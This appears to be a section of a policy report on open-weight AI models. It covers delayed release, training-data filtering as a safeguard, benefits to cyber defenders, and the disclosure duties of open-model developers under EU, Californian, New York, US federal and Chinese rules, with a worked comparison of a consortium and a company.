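A short delay before release gives developers some of the benefits of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that security partners vetted by Z.ai took part in the evaluation. Two weeks is enough time to find some serious problems, but not enough for most organisations to prepare for a new kind of attack.

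### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers may be able to protect open models more durably by removing dangerous material before training than by training the models to refuse questions. Refusal training may leave the dangerous information in the model, while removing the material beforehand leaves less for anyone to uncover.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other organisations trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the subject as models whose safeguards were added after the initial training.

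Filtering offers limited protection. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. Enough retraining on the relevant material could presumably restore what the filter removed. The experiment used fairly small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. Filtering comes too late for models people have already downloaded, and it may make a model less useful to scientists who develop vaccines.

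Skills are probably harder to filter out than facts. Writing a program that exploits a flaw draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have. Removing all of that knowledge would also make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

### What defenders gain

Open weights suit many defenders because they can run the model on their own computers. A hospital can examine its network without sending confidential records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model during an investigation.

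Open models can also be very cheap. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices help attackers, but they could help defenders more if defenders have the staff to act on the results, because defenders have to search all their software for flaws while an attacker needs only one.

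Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on the model. They can search their own private code, which an outsider may not have, and monitor their systems for signs of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues cite Google's use of language models to explain what malicious software does, which saves analysts time.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is more plausible for a technology company with its own engineers, or for a supplier that can protect many customers at once. The network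 company Cisco has tried to help other defenders by releasing Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

Open weights also make it easier to measure the danger. Irregular tested the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released publicly, and other researchers can repeat such tests on the same weights even if Z.ai later replaces the model. Outside researchers needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview. Researchers also need open models to test methods such as training-data filtering, because they have to attack the weights to find out whether the protection lasts.

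A restricted release can give defenders a different advantage. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before malicious hackers had a similar model. Organisations without early access had to rely on others to find their flaws, or wait for a public model that attackers would get at the same time. Early warning also helps only if somebody has time to act on it, and many open-source projects have too few people to fix their flaws.

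## What must developers of open models disclose by law?

In the European Union, the developer of an open model must at least publish a summary of the model's training data and adopt a copyright policy. It is exempt from most other documentation requirements unless the model is among the most capable. California and New York make no exception for open weights, but their laws cover only very large models. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, and its plan for testing models before release leaves out open ones.

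### Duties and exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as one if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it and it can produce language, images or video. A common estimate of the operations used in training is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^23, so even fairly small models count. A program that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing power its developer used.

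The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text of the law as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for developers:

1. Keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and cannot do.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights.
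4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using an official template.

Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required. DeepSeek must therefore summarise the data behind V4 despite its MIT licence.

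A summary is much less than the Open Source Initiative asks for, because nobody could rebuild a model from it. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, similarly criticizes the EU's definition as minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

The EU is stricter about commercial terms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if its licence allows only research, requires large users to get extra permission or charges for commercial use. The licences for Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 would probably fail this test, since all three limit selling access. A developer may still sell optional services alongside a free model. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. The Initiative's definition, by contrast, requires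 that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

### When the exemption ends

The licence makes no difference once a model has "systemic risk", which broadly means that its abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek trained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens, so by the formula above, the training exceeded that threshold if the model uses more than about 50 billion parameters per token.

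The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. The developer then has all four ordinary duties, whatever the model's licence. It must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power used to train it suggests, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, which is sensible because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

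Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content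 or joined informal talks. The duty to publish this summary also applies to open-source developers. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48 reported in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing their answers.

The Act's bans also apply to open models. One that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Open image models had already caused substantial harm of this kind.

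### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It puts most of its duties on "large" developers, meaning those that, together with the organisations that control them or that they control, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

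| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt when doing academic research |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

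The New York deadline comes from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the fines come from a summary of the bill on the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

A developer's duties under California law begin when it "deploys" a model, which includes letting other people copy or modify it, so publishing weights clearly counts. By the day of release, the developer must publish a short report giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the developer's contact details. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must follow its own safety framework too, so the state can fine it for breaking commitments that would otherwise be voluntary.

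California's definition of a catastrophic risk partly avoids the problem of small increases in risk that add up. A developer may disregard dangerous information from its model if people can already find it in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A rival's open-weight model does not count as such a source, so information available only from one release does not become part of the baseline for the next. The exclusion does not cover a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself.

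Much of what developers report under this law stays private. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to release them under public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports.

New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act before they finished it. Illinois's SB 315 requires such audits starting in 2028. An audit should make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, but neither the auditor nor the developer can inspect private copies of an open model.

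### US federal policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It did not think the evidence of marginal risk justified restrictions, and it wanted the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models more strongly, as a source of innovation and American influence, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

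In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allowed the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that August's plan for these reviews was voluntary and exempted open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might later examine an open-weight model that made a breakthrough. The White House did not intend to publish the plan.

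The exemption fits the Action Plan, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is the last chance to keep a serious problem in open weights from spreading. An exemption for clearly weaker models would be easier to defend, because testing them would take up developers' time and add little protection.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 deals with internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a way for companies to police themselves, and it is not enforceable in court. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that by November the administration was considering requiring American companies to state on their websites when they use Chinese models. Customers would learn that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, but not how Alibaba trained it.

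### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules cover a company that builds a public chatbot from open weights, but they do not clearly cover a laboratory that only posts the weights.

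Under the commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal on sharing leading models abroad, developers of open-source models would themselves have to deal with the government before release, although approval would be automatic. The proposal would not give the public any more information about the models.

### The same model from a consortium and a company

Suppose a consortium of American universities and a large American company each release the same model in March 2027. The model uses 500 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Both developers let anyone download the weights under the permissive Apache licence. The consortium is a separate organisation with an income of $40 million, and no university controls it.

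| When | Who receives the information | Consortium | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing it will pass the EU threshold | European Commission | Estimate of computing power | The same |
| By release | Public, under EU law | Summary of training content | The same |
| By release | Companies building on the model, under EU law | Its abilities and limits | The same |
| By release | Public, under California law | Short report | Short report, safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
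| By release | Public, under New York law | Nothing, if the university exemption applies | Safety framework and report on the model |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Summary of risks from using its models internally |
| After a serious incident | EU, California and New York authorities | Reports to the EU and California | Reports to all three |

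Both must also have a copyright policy and a representative in the EU, and must give EU regulators the full technical documentation on request. The Apache licence does not change these duties because the model is far above the threshold for systemic risk.

The consortium might be able to reduce its duties in two ways. The EU rules apply to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving them away. A consortium with no customers could argue that its release is purely academic, but that argument would be weaker if its members sold related services. New York exempts accredited universities, and the consortium would have to show that this exemption also covers a separate body set up by universities. Legislators exempted Empire AI, a research consortium in the state, by name, so other consortia may not be covered automatically.

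If one large university had trained the model itself, New York's exemption would probably apply. But many universities take in more than $500 million a year, so California might treat that university as a large developer. So an academic project's legal form could matter more than its decision to publish the weights.

The penalties differ too. California can fine only large developers under this law. The EU could fine up to €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and up to €15 million for the consortium, a large share of its budget.

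If the model were trained with a quarter of the computing power, it would fall outside both state laws but still count as a systemic risk in the EU. If it were trained with a fortieth, or 3 × 10^24 operations, both developers could normally use the open-source exemption and would need only the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

### What developers cannot do after release

Developers can keep updating their documents after they release an open model, but they lose most of their control over the model itself. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but a recall cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. The EU also expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and they cannot fully do this for downloaded copies.

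Incident reporting is also difficult, because a developer that doesn't receive users' requests may never discover an incident, and California's 15-day reporting period begins only when it does. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acknowledged part of this problem in a memorandum when she signed the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the memorandum says that if an unaffiliated person has modified the model, the developer's report may explain the limits of what it knows. That is fair to the developer, but the state may still learn very little about the incident.

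The person who modified the model may have no duty to report anything either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in this example, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations. Removing its refusals would probably take a tiny fraction of that. Other laws still apply to people who use the altered model to commit crimes, but the authorities have to find them first.

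*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still use export controls after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, regulators could ask hosting companies who pays to run a model, but not who runs a private copy.

The timing of disclosure matters more for open weights than for hosted models. The EU's notice can arrive before training begins, which gives regulators months to ask questions. California allows a developer to publish its risk summary on the day of release, when thousands of people may already be downloading the weights. To give outsiders time to object, legislators could require developers of the largest open-weight models to disclose their test results several weeks before release.
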